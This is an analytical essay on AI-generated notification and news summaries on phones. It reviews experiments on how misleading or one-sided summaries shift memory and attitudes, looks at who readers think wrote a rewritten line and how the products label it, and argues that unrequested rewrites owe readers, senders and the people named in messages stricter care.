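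Results from other experiments are more mixed. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading AI summary had slightly more false memories than people who read an honest one or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that introduced the same kind of misinformation in conversation had a much clearer effect.

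Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) used only text, which is closer to messages, in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and returned a day later to read an AI-generated police report. Errors in such a report could distort what people remembered and how they saw the incident, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Two safeguards, one of which involved active review, gave partial protection, but few people actively review what appears on a lock screen.

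In these experiments, participants saw the true version before the summary. A lock screen reverses that order, so the memory results fit it poorly. They fit an inbox better, because Mail still shows its short summary under an email after the reader has read the whole thing. Suppose someone reads on Monday that a trip is off unless Sam finds a car, then scans the inbox on Wednesday and sees "Trip is off". That person is in much the same position as the participants, who also saw a false summary after the true version.

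Even then, people barely register a detail like a road sign in a cartoon. A summary calling a dead relative "critically ill" was not going to make an iPhone owner forget the death. The danger is greater for times, places and conditions that the reader took in once and didn't think about again. Such details make up much of ordinary correspondence.

### When the summary comes first

On a lock screen, the reader sees the rewrite before the original, if they see the original at all. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested that order with product reviews in *First Impressions* (2026). They asked 278 American adults to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags as if buying them for a friend. Everyone first saw the seller's description of a product. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After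 each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

The summaries were Amazon's own, which the researchers had edited into a favourable and an unfavourable version. Each set of reviews was also all good or all bad. This let the researchers measure how far a source pulled people in its own direction:

influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × v

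Here v is +1 for a favourable source and −1 for an unfavourable one. On average, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in its own direction. The size of this shift varied greatly with position, and the effect of position can be calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| When people saw the AI summary | Pull of an unfavourable summary | Pull of a favourable summary |
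|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| After the reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

Wang and colleagues connect the difference between the columns with earlier findings that bad reviews sway buyers more than good ones. It may be partly because the seller's description had already raised ratings, leaving a favourable summary little room to raise them further. The difference between the rows is more relevant to phones. A summary had roughly twice the effect when nothing else had yet shaped the reader's opinion, which is almost always the case when a notification arrives.

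The reviews changed people's attitudes about equally whether they were read before or after the summary. When the reviews and summary disagreed, attitudes changed in 78 per cent of cases after people read the reviews and in 54 per cent after they read the summary. This is the best evidence that reading the original corrects most of the false impression left by a summary.

Participants were poor judges of how much the summary had affected them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but by the researchers' count it had more influence than the reviews in 27 to 28 per cent. The true gap may be wider, because Wang and colleagues give almost the same figure, 28 per cent, for just the cases in which the summary had more influence but the participant ranked the reviews higher. Any cases in which the participant rightly ranked the summary higher should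 be added to that figure.

However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it compares two different things, since a person can find the reviews more helpful and still know that the summary changed their mind. The result still suggests that readers who say they ignore AI summaries may not be ignoring them.

The figures themselves won't apply to notifications. The edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and an opinion about a dog leash is easier to shift than a belief about whether one's sister is driving. Most important, the survey put the reviews on the screen, so every participant had to read them, whereas someone reading a notification sees the original message only by tapping.

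### One-sided summaries on a search page

The two versions of each Amazon summary contradicted each other, so one of them had to be unfaithful to the reviews. A summary can also mislead by choosing among true statements. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of something close to this. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

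Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 people saw only the results. The summary therefore added no information to the page and left out half of the argument, much as the line about Nina's father leaves out the message that mattered.

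People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than the control group did, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. These shifts are small, at 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the benefit group would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the summary had no effect.

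Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy views by about a third of a point each. Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

The summaries of benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the topic. If the same holds for messages, a summary influences readers most when the message tells them something new, and people usually send messages for that reason.

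When asked afterwards whether they had seen a summary, 387 of the 2,004 participants answered wrongly, including some who thought they had seen one but hadn't. Only participants who remembered a summary and said they had read it rated its usefulness. The degrees of freedom in that analysis imply about 1,209 ratings from the 1,608 people who had a summary on their page, so about a quarter of them had either skipped it or forgotten it. The average shifts include these people, so the effect on those who did read the summary was probably larger. The data don't show whether people who failed to notice a summary were influenced by it anyway.

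A search page gives readers much more to check a summary against than a lock screen does. Participants could see all twelve results, though they couldn't click on them, and they spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The median participant finished the whole study in four and a half minutes. A one-sided summary still swayed them, even though the other side of the argument was on the same screen. A notification doesn't show the other side, which ought to make the effect stronger. But the effect may matter less for most messages, such as one about when the pie will be done, because they don't argue for a view that the reader might accept or resist.

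The test for material change compares people who saw only a summary with people who saw only the original, but none of these experiments did. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes one that did, at the University of California, San Diego. In that experiment, 83.7 per cent of people said they would buy a product after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3 per cent after reading the original reviews. If the reviews were more mixed than the summary, as that gap suggests, the summary changed what about three in ten readers would do. This experiment also concerns shopping, and a summary of many opinions can be slanted more easily than a summary of one text.

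Shortening a text can help readers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recalled more from summarised texts than from full ones. An accurate one-line summary on a lock screen may leave a busy reader better informed than a long email they wouldn't have finished.

### If the line is only a prompt to open the message

There is a good argument that all this matters less than it seems. Many people open a message when they get a notification, whatever the summary contains. Someone who wants to answer a friend will usually open the conversation and see the friend's own words. In the shopping experiment, the original words largely undid the summary's effect. On this view, a bad rewrite is a minor problem that lasts only until the reader opens the message.

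For many messages, readers surely do open the original after seeing the summary. Almost everyone who posted a screenshot of a bad summary of a private message must have done so, but we can't tell from their screenshots what share of all readers did.

The nearest evidence comes from search. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared above the results. Searchers can stop once they have an answer, so the finding probably applies best to news alerts, delivery updates and receipts, which need no reply, and least to a question from a friend. Much of the time summaries save also has to come from messages that people leave unopened or open later.

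Which messages people open also depends on the content of the summary line. Almost anyone would open the full text after reading "House flooded", but fewer would after "Oven is off", because it leaves them nothing to do. When alarm makes people look, the errors that go unnoticed are mostly reassuring ones. As an invented example, suppose a phone produces ten false lines, five alarming and five reassuring, and readers open nine in ten of the alarming messages but only three in ten of the reassuring ones. On average they open six of the ten messages, and 3.5 of the four they leave unopened are reassuring.

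When a reader opens the chat also matters. If Nina's brother opens it at four o'clock tomorrow, their father will already have missed his appointment, but a count of opened messages would still include the brother as a reader who checked.

A maker could measure much of this by having the phones of consenting volunteers show a summary for some messages and the first words of the original for others, chosen at random. Each phone would record how many messages its owner opened within an hour, and would need to report only the counts, not the text. Detecting a fall in the share opened from 50 to 45 per cent would take roughly 1,600 messages in each group, or more if each volunteer supplied many of them.

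## Whose words the reader thinks they are seeing

A reader who never opens the message has only the notification to go by in judging who wrote its text. It usually shows the sender's name and icon, just as it would if the sender had written the words. If Nina's brother reads "Nina is free to drive Dad to the clinic tomorrow" under Nina's name and she doesn't turn up, he will be angry with her.

### Goffman's three roles

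In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they express. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three, according to the EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation. But different people can fill them. *Participation* (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who reads out a statement that a speech writer composed for a head of state.

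In an ordinary news alert, the phone is the animator, an editor is the author and the publisher is the principal. An AI rewrite changes the author but keeps the publisher's name and icon.

| What people see or hear | Who chose the words | Whose position it seems to be | Did that party approve the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state's statement | Speech writer | Head of state | Normally |
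| A BBC alert as sent | BBC editor | BBC | Yes |
| A BBC alert as rewritten | Apple's model | BBC | No |
| A text the sender drafted with AI | Model, perhaps with edits | Sender | Yes |
| Nina's texts as rewritten | The phone's model | Nina | No |

Whether the apparent speaker agreed to the words matters most. Heads of state answer for words they didn't write because they agreed to have them read out, and someone who sends an AI draft has agreed to it in the same way. The BBC never agreed to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which Apple's AI wrote as a summary of BBC news, and Apple wasn't asserting it either. The alert had an author but no real principal, meaning nobody who stood behind the claim, and readers had good reason to assume that the BBC did.

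*Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband, Don, said. Ann speaks the words but holds Don accountable as their author. Showing a line under a sender's name on a phone similarly attributes the words to the sender. But unlike the phone's reader, Ann's listeners can hear that she is telling a story, and they can ask her whether Don really put it that way.

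Grammar sometimes shows that a message has been rewritten. Apple's summary of a break-up text, "wants belongings from the apartment", can't be the girlfriend's own wording unless she refers to herself in the third person. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses this habit, called illeism, in connection with Goffman's roles. The Pixel's summary of the text about the pie kept the fiancée's "I", so it was warmer but also easier to mistake for her own words. Summaries of news alerts lack this clue because headlines are already in the third person.

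### The labels in use

An iPhone shows summaries in italics with a special icon, which appears at the start of the text in the Messages app, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to use Apple Intelligence to summarize emails, articles, and other text*. Owners who know this convention can tell that the phone shortened the message, but others see italics, which in print usually indicate emphasis, a title or a foreign word.

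iOS 26 added the caption "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" to news summaries, and 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports that it stays on every one. Summaries from other kinds of app got no caption. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* lists the three categories offered at setup as news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else. Apple therefore gave its clearest label to summaries of news from senders who had complained publicly, while summaries of messages from friends and relatives got only italics and an icon.

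This may have changed in iOS 27. Courier's description of that version, written before its release, showed a stack of news alerts summarised in one italic line under the same caption. Apple's current guide explains how to choose which apps to summarise, but not the italics, the caption, or how to tell a summary from an original.

Google's labels in Discover became harder to find as its AI wrote more of each card. The first AI summaries there each carried a warning that AI had generated them and could make mistakes, according to Engadget's *Google adds AI-generated summaries to Discover*. In the later test of AI headlines, readers had to tap "See more" to find the notice, and even then it didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both, according to MobileSyrup (2025). The notice also didn't name Google. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines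 with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) predicted that readers would get angry at publications over headlines Google had written.

According to Android Authority, by January 2026 a careful reader could also recognise an AI headline by the "+11" or similar after the outlet's name. Another sign was the lack of the Follow button that appears on a single outlet's card, though few readers will notice that it is missing.

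9to5Google found the AI-generated headline "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" on a Tom's Hardware article about someone who cancelled a graphics card order and received the card anyway. The article contained nothing about scams. Readers who thought Tom's Hardware had written the headline would believe the outlet had accused Amazon of fraud.

| Rewrite | Sign visible at once | Does it name the maker? | How to reach the original |
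|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, personal and work apps (iOS 26) | Icon and italics | No | Open the stack or message |
| iPhone, news apps (iOS 26) | Icon, italics and caption | Yes | Open the stack |
| Pixel, chat apps | Sparkle icon | No | Tap or expand |
| Google Discover (January 2026) | "+11" or similar after the outlet's name | No | Tap the outlet's name, then find the story |

A caption that names Apple is more useful than "Generated with AI" because a reader can complain to Apple. It also gives the statement something closer to a principal, a party that stands behind the words, though Apple does so only weakly, since it warns at setup that a summary could "misrepresent the meaning of the original notification".

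### Noticing a label and understanding it

Most people don't question whether AI wrote a personal message, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *Most People Do Not Realize When a Personal Message They Receive* (2026). A label has to make them question it at a glance. The experiment with AI summaries on a search page isn't encouraging, since nearly one participant in five was wrong afterwards about whether the page had included a summary. The summary was about 100 words long and took up far more space than a sparkle icon.

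Readers who notice a label may still not understand it. Barrison, Platt and colleagues interviewed 30 American patients, sampled across ages and education levels, about AI-drafted replies from doctors. None of the patients had experience of such drafts. They read four invented cases with written disclosure statements, and nearly half couldn't identify AI as the writer of the draft, according to the abstract reprinted by Hindi (2026) in *Focus on AI*. They had full sentences to read and an interviewer asking about them, which made the test much easier than interpreting an icon on a lock screen.

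The finding doesn't transfer exactly to phones, because "the phone shortened this" is a simpler idea than the shared authorship of a reply that AI drafted and a doctor approved. Those statements may also have been poorly worded. But the patients' other answers are still relevant. Most of them wanted disclosure anyway because they felt they had a right to the information, and the most worried wanted an explanation in advance. Apple's warning at setup is one such explanation, but someone who sees it in September may not remember it when a text arrives in March.

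A reader who sees an AI icon beside an apology might wrongly conclude that the sender used AI to write it, which could harm the sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues gave 399 people short scenarios in which a message was or wasn't labelled as AI-assisted. People took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Warm messages earned the sender less credit, and cold ones did less damage. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which recipients found AI-mediated messages less authentic, especially apologies.

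If a reader misreads the icon in this way, a sender who typed every word of an apology could lose some of the credit for it. If the reader understands the icon correctly, the same effect might help the sender. The summary of the girlfriend's texts was colder than what she wrote, but a boyfriend who blames the phone for "wants belongings from the apartment" will think no worse of her. Khadpe and colleagues tested neither situation, since all their labels were about AI that had helped the sender.

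### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who took nearly all the blame for the accident even though the plant had known filter problems and a poorly designed control interface.

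Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that blame shifted in the opposite direction, from a person to an AI. They had 113 students each chat by phone with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, the pair had ten minutes to agree on how to rank nine people for five places in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script, agreeing with some students and refusing to agree with others. Half the students used WhatsApp, and the other half used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that offered AI-written replies to tap and send. The partner never used those replies.

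Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage. Hohenstein and Jung dropped 15 conversations with unusual wording and analysed the remaining 98. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Conversation | Partner's share | Student's own share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, WhatsApp | 83.5% | 16.5% | Not offered |
| Failed, Allo | 64.0% | 20.1% | 15.8% |
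| Successful, WhatsApp | 48.2% | 51.8% | Not offered |
| Successful, Allo | 47.5% | 48.3% | 4.3% |

When the conversation failed, the partner's share of the blame was 19 points lower in the app with AI replies, and most of the difference went to the AI. A few students must have blamed the AI heavily, because its share falls to 7.5 per cent without the highest and lowest fifths of the answers, though that is still reliably above zero. In successful conversations, the AI got no statistically significant share of the credit.

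The design somewhat exaggerates the shift. Students who used WhatsApp had only two boxes, "Me" and "My partner", and people who see a third box tend to put something in it. But students also rated an uncooperative partner as more trustworthy in Allo, which is harder to attribute to an extra box. The two apps may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

In Hohenstein and Jung's experiment, the AI wrote none of the partner's messages, which is the most useful detail for unsolicited rewrites. The students knew an AI was present because the app kept offering them replies, and some blamed it for a quarrel anyway. When an AI writes the line on a lock screen, the reader may not know that it did, so the sender is likely to absorb the blame. Elish's original meaning of the moral crumple zone therefore fits the BBC and Nina better than Hohenstein and Jung's version does. This is a prediction,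 since their experiment didn't include a message that software had altered on its way to the reader.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used AI to produce personalised texts. The participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the texts, yet they didn't publicly declare that AI had written them. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs.

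Those participants could at least read what would appear under their names. The sender of a rewritten message had no influence on the new wording, so by the same logic should feel no ownership of it, but the reader will treat it as the sender's. The maker is in a similar position to a ghostwriter who publishes a client's article without showing it to the client. Draxler and colleagues also found that people conceal AI authorship. That finding doesn't apply to senders, who have nothing to conceal, but it may apply to makers, who also decide how visible to make the AI's part.

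### How it feels to be described wrongly

Senders rarely see the summaries that phones make of their messages, so there is little evidence about how they would react. In the closest study, *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarised an older woman's daily life for her son. The researchers first showed sample summaries to 12 people with an older relative and to two older adults. Hardly anyone objected. One of the older women called herself "an open book" and said she had nothing to hide.

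The researchers then tried the system with one family for three months. The mother was 81, healthy and independent, and lived alone with a dog. Her son, 51, lived twenty minutes away. A smartwatch and 33 sensors in her apartment recorded her movements, and a model turned the records into a daily report. She received each report about an hour before he did and could delete any sentence or add a message. If she did nothing, the report went to him.

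At the first interview she complained that the reports were inaccurate. When the researchers went through several days with her, she found one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep after 5:30 one morning, and was surprised there weren't more. She objected to the overall picture they gave. One report had her "mostly sedentary", doing light activity around the home and probably preparing meals. "The summary makes it look like I do absolutely nothing," she said. She walked the dog three times a day, but nearly all the sensors were indoors, several of them in the kitchen, so the model had much more data about her snacks than her walks.

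Every sentence in that report could pass a check for faithfulness. The fault was in what it selected, as it was when an iPhone summarized a chat full of lunch plans as "Analysts are insufferable". A colleague who had also written something friendly and practical that morning might reasonably resent the impression that summary gives.

The researchers first had the model report when she left the apartment, and she found the results "a little bit better". They later gave it details of her routine so that it would mention more of her day, but it then reported a nap when she had actually been at the doctor's. It also mentioned a yoga class from the community's calendar that she hadn't attended. She wrote to her son to correct both errors and suggested that the report should just say that mom had woken up alive, which he took as a joke. She told the researchers she knew the errors weren't a big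 deal, but added, "I don't know why it annoys me, but it does."

She worried more about how her son would interpret the reports than about what they disclosed. When the model began highlighting changes in her heart rate, she feared he would be alarmed, and she later deleted a sentence about a spike. He had found the information interesting and wasn't concerned. Over the 90 days on which reports went out, she deleted a total of ten sentences on three days and sent him five messages. In one, she explained that she had a fever and couldn't stop coughing on a day the report had described as restful.

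One family can't show how common these reactions are. Li and colleagues chose a family with little at stake, paid the participants, and checked most of the reports before releasing them. The source was also sensor data, so none of her words were changed and nobody could think she had written the report. This last difference probably makes the study understate how much people would mind a bad rewrite of their own messages. She minded an unflattering account even though its narrator was plainly someone else, whereas Nina would find a false statement in her own name.

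But the mother knew what her son was reading and could correct it within the hour. A sender normally finds out about a bad summary only if the reader mentions it, so most senders will never be annoyed by one or have the chance to correct it.

### Keeping the voices apart

The family's web page separated the mother's words from the model's fairly well. Her own messages appeared at the top, while the report below called her "your loved one" and often named the sensor behind a statement. The son found those sources useful. By the end he thought the AI phrased things in a way that "could be alarming", but he was used to its phrasing and checked the numbers himself. It would have been much harder for him to discount the alarming wording if he had thought his mother was writing.

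A lock screen has less room, but a designer could separate the voices there in several ways, one of which is to quote. For Nina's four messages, the phone could show "I'm not free to drive him" in quotation marks. That takes 25 characters, about half as many as the false summary. Nina is the author and the principal of every word, and the model only selects which words to show. It could still select badly, for example by quoting the message about the blue folder, but then her brother would have incomplete information, not a false promise from Nina. The phone would need to quote whole messages or clauses, since a model that may cut anywhere can turn "I'm not free" into "free".

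The phone could also label the line as a summary, with a heading such as "Nina's messages, summarised". Unlike any icon, this attributes the messages to Nina and the wording to the phone. It should also make readers less likely to think Nina used AI, because it specifies what the software did. However, the heading takes 27 characters, and the Pixel's summary of the text about the pie saved only 23. "Nina says" would be shorter, but it would make a false summary worse by presenting it as a report of what she said.

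The phone could also show the original under the summary. Google tried something like this in Discover, where some cards kept the publisher's headline and added an AI summary, according to Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good*. The AI text sometimes belonged to another story, but readers could notice because the real headline was on the same card. This arrangement makes little sense for a single short message, because the phone could show the message instead of a summary. It suits a long email or a large stack of messages, where the phone could show the sentence that the summary's main claim depends on.

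On present evidence, quotation protects the sender best, a visible original gives the reader the best chance of catching an error, and a heading mainly corrects the attribution. This ranking comes from reasoning about the roles and from experiments on other kinds of text. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing volunteers the same false line in each design for three seconds, then asking who wrote it, whether they believed it and whom they would blame if it turned out to be wrong.

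### Whether a label is enough

Apple first responded to the BBC's complaint by promising a clearer label. The case for a label is better than the BBC allowed. A reader who knows that the phone wrote a line can treat it with suspicion, as the son learned to do, and open the original before acting. A label also gives the sender a defence. Nina can point to the icon and tell her brother that she never wrote the line, and a publisher's readers can complain to the company that can fix the model.

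All of this helps readers blame the right party for an error, but it does much less to stop them believing the error. In the road-sign experiment, whether people thought an AI or a professional transcriber had written the misleading summary made no significant difference to their memory. The experiment tested their memory of a video they had watched a day or two earlier, so it doesn't settle the question for messages. Still, someone with no other information about tomorrow's appointment will probably act on what they read, whoever wrote it. A label also doesn't help a third party such as Rafael Nadal.

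Italics label every summary, whether true or false, so they don't show readers which ones to doubt. To catch all the errors, readers would have to open every message, and then the summaries would save them no time.

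## Whether an unrequested rewrite carries a stricter duty

A reader who taps a button to summarise an email also gets AI-written text that may be wrong, perhaps from the same model that writes the lines on the lock screen. So it isn't obvious that a maker owes more care when the phone rewrites a message unasked. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The reader did not choose to risk an error in this message.
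2. The reader is unlikely to check the rewrite against the original.
3. Nobody tells the sender about the rewrite, so the sender cannot correct it.
4. The rewrite appears in the sender's place.
5. The assistant could have left the original alone.
6. Therefore an unsolicited rewrite should meet a higher standard than a summary that someone requested.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people who impose a risk on others must take more care if they could easily avoid doing so and the others didn't choose the risk and can't see it. Most people accept something like this elsewhere. For example, a passenger who tells a taxi driver to hurry accepts some of the danger, but pedestrians haven't agreed to it.

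### A secretary who passes on messages

Suppose Nina's brother has a secretary, and his messages arrive at the office on paper. How much he can fairly complain depends on what he asked the secretary to do.

| What the employer asked for | What the secretary does | Fair grounds for complaint |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this letter" | Writes a note and hands it back with the letter | The note contains something false |
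| "Give me the gist of my post every morning" | Clips a note to each letter | The same, or the note omits something he would have acted on |
| "Only bring me what matters" | Sorts the post and passes on some of it unaltered | An important letter stayed in the tray |
| Nothing, but the office manager ordered notes for all staff | Clips a note to each letter | A false or incomplete note, and nobody asked him |
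| Nothing | Retypes Nina's letter in fewer words over her name and files the original | The retyping itself, even if it is accurate |

A secretary who writes "Nina is free to drive" is at fault in every row with a note. Asking for a summary doesn't give anyone permission to invent things, so a higher standard for unrequested rewrites can't mean that requested summaries may contain a few false claims.

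The request matters more when the secretary is unsure what a letter means. If the employer asks for a summary of a letter with an ambiguous line, the secretary has to write something and can add that the line was unclear. A secretary whom nobody asked can pass the letter on as it is, so has no excuse for guessing. The stricter duty is therefore mostly about when to rewrite at all. It also leaves less room for omissions, because the employer has not asked for a summary and so has not decided that the gist of that letter is enough.

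A secretary who summarizes a letter from Nina knows the family, can ring her, and hears about it when a note is wrong. A phone has none of these advantages, but it keeps the original a tap away rather than in a filing cabinet, and it marks its summaries, if faintly. The closest match is probably a secretary who covers the letter with a summary slip that has Nina's name at the top and the secretary's own initials in one corner. That is less outrageous than retyping the letter, though a busy employer could still mistake the summary for Nina's own words.

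### Consent by setting

An owner who turned on the rewriting feature, picked three chat apps and read a warning seems to have chosen to take the risk. People give standing consent to many things, such as a spam filter that sorts their email without asking about each message.

OpenAI (2025) accepts consent of this kind in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An assistant that acts for someone needs a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy", and a product's design can establish that scope. In OpenAI's example, a user has selected a setting that applies code changes automatically, so the assistant edits the code without asking again. OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation teach people to approve everything. If a phone asked for permission to summarise messages forty times a day, its owner would soon approve each request without thinking.

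The first premise is therefore weak for owners who turned summaries on deliberately. It is much stronger for someone who finds them on after an update, since that person never agreed to have messages summarized. Even the deliberate owner agreed only to shorter messages, and probably didn't imagine that a summary could turn a sister's refusal into an offer.

The bigger problem with the objection is that consent covers only the person who gives it. Nina's brother can accept for himself the risk of missing a detail, but he can't accept on Nina's behalf the risk that a rewrite will make her seem to promise something she refused to do. Even if a perfect consent screen settled what the maker owes the reader, the sender would still have the same complaint.

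### Checking, and whether a warning is enough

The experiments on AI summaries suggest that readers check less than they should, although nobody has measured this on lock screens. But people who request summaries often don't check them either, because they ask for a summary of a long report to avoid reading it.

The second premise, that the reader is unlikely to check, therefore doesn't separate requested from unrequested rewrites as clearly as it seems to. Someone who asks for a summary at least knows they are getting one and has chosen a text for which a summary will do, whereas someone glancing at a lock screen may not realise there is anything to check. A better premise would be that the reader may not know the message has been rewritten.

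Makers can answer that they warn people, and that an adult who ignores a warning bears some responsibility for what follows. Apple, for example, told owners in red type that summarising news could change the meaning of headlines. The argument seems right about the reader's own losses. If an owner has read the warning and still pays a bill based on a one-line summary, without opening the email, the mistake is partly the owner's.

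A warning that AI summaries may be wrong doesn't give readers a practical way to avoid errors, because checking every summary against the original message would cancel the time saved. The sender and the people named in a message never see the warning, so it can't shift any responsibility to them.

### What senders give up when they press send

A recipient is free to skim a message, laugh at it, delete it unread or have a friend pass on the gist. On this view, since senders aren't entitled to the recipient's attention, they have little claim to a faithful rewrite on the recipient's own phone.

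Senders give up control over what recipients do with a message, but they keep some interest in what other people claim they wrote. If a friend reads Nina's messages and tells her brother "Nina says she can drive", the friend has made a false claim about Nina, and she can object even though she had no right to her brother's full attention. Publishers sometimes confuse control over how their work is presented with the right to object to false claims about what they wrote. CJR quotes The Verge's complaint that Google seems to believe that publishers lack "an inherent right to market our own work that way", meaning with carefully written headlines. Publishers may lack that right, but they can still object to a false headline beside their name, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

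The third premise, that senders can't correct a rewrite they never see, is true of current phones. Makers may have a decent reason for not showing senders the rewrite, though. Telling Nina how her brother's phone had summarised her messages would also reveal something about his settings and perhaps about what he had read. If privacy rules out correction afterwards, the maker has to rely on preventing errors, which is a reason for more caution before rewriting.

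The fourth premise is open to an objection from truncated previews, which also appear in the sender's place and can mislead. But truncated previews contain only the sender's own words and visibly break off, and senders can plan for them. People who write to hundreds of parents or customers have learned to put the main point in the first line because they know the preview will show it. They can't plan in the same way for wording that a model will generate on each recipient's phone.

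### What leaving the original alone would cost

A lock screen that leaves a message alone usually shows as much of it as fits. This works very well for Nina's chat, where the latest message is "I'm not free to drive him". But the first two lines of a long school email may be a greeting and a remark about the weather, and a summary such as "Friday's trip is cancelled" is far more useful. The fifth premise is therefore strong for short messages and weaker for longer ones.

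This bears on the objection that many small savings of time outweigh rare errors. Let s be the seconds a rewrite saves, p the share of rewrites with an error that the reader acts on, and L the average loss from such an error, converted into seconds. Rewriting is worthwhile on average if:

s > p × L

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947. A person must take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Here the precaution is to show the original, and its burden is the time the reader would have saved by reading only the rewrite.

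The Pixel's summary of the text about the pie saved 23 characters, or about one second of reading. Suppose, for illustration, that readers act on an error in one rewrite in 1,000. Saving one second is then worthwhile only if the average error does less harm than losing 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A missed clinic appointment does much more harm than that, though plenty of other errors would do less. If the phone reduces a 300-word email to 15 words, a reader who never opens the email saves about 71 seconds. That saving is worthwhile unless the average error does more harm than losing nearly 20 hours. The objection therefore succeeds for long emails but seems weak for short texts.

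Having more users doesn't change this. Saving one second a hundred million times saves more than three years in total, but at the same assumed rate, people also act on 100,000 errors.

Some philosophers would reject the sum altogether. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, receiving painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the rescuers shouldn't wait for the match to end, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint compares with his. By the same reasoning, no number of saved seconds would make up for one missed treatment.

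But the technician is already in pain, whereas a summary creates a tiny risk of serious harm for a great many people. People accept such risks for convenience whenever they drive to the shops. This is a good reply for readers, who bear the risk but also save a few seconds. It is weaker for Nadal, because the summary contained a false story about his private life and saved him no time.

### If the models get better

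Better models should make fewer errors, which might eventually make a duty of extra care unnecessary. Readers could trust better summaries more and open fewer messages, so each remaining error would do more damage, but only up to a limit. If readers now leave 40 per cent of messages unopened, that share can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most. Even then, a model that made a tenth as many errors would reduce the harm to a quarter of its present level.

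So the objection mostly holds for outright false lines, at least in the long run. It doesn't help people reading summaries today, and a maker that relies on it should be willing to publish how far its error rate has fallen.

A more capable model would help less with omissions. Even the most capable model couldn't tell from Nina's four messages that her brother had assumed she would drive. It might guess, or it might learn enough about the family to know, but learning that much would require access to far more of their lives than one chat. Better writing also doesn't settle whose preference counts when the sender wanted to sound angry and the reader would rather not hear the anger.

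### Reader, sender and the people named

The maker owes the reader a line that contains nothing false and doesn't hide anything the reader would have acted on. The reader can waive part of this duty, for instance by choosing very short summaries. The maker's duty to senders is narrower. The maker must not attribute to them anything they didn't say, but doesn't owe it to them to pass on every point. The reader can't waive this duty. People whom a message merely mentions have the simplest claim, which is that the rewrite must not add anything false about them. They are the least likely to learn of an error.

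A single error in a rewrite can wrong the reader, the sender and the person the message describes. The Decoder reports that Apple's model, given an AI Forensics test text about two clients, assigned a positive result to the gay client. In a real message, the reader would believe something without grounds, the sender would appear to have disclosed a client's medical result, and the client would have a stranger's test result attributed to him. Leaving it unclear which client had tested positive would have avoided all three harms. OpenAI's Model Spec gives a small example of this approach. When a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse", the right reply refers to "your nurse" and the wrong one refers to "her".

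The interests don't always align. A former partner might text, "You're pathetic. I'll be outside your office at six whether you like it or not," and a phone might summarize this as "Wants to meet you outside your office at six". The summary spares the reader an insult in the middle of a meeting, and many people would be grateful. But it also makes a threat look like an appointment. The reader may walk out at six unprepared, perhaps with a colleague who knows even less about the danger. The reasons to keep the wording are the reader's safety and the colleague's. Fidelity to the sender is a poor reason, because the summary makes him look better than he deserves and he has little to complain about.

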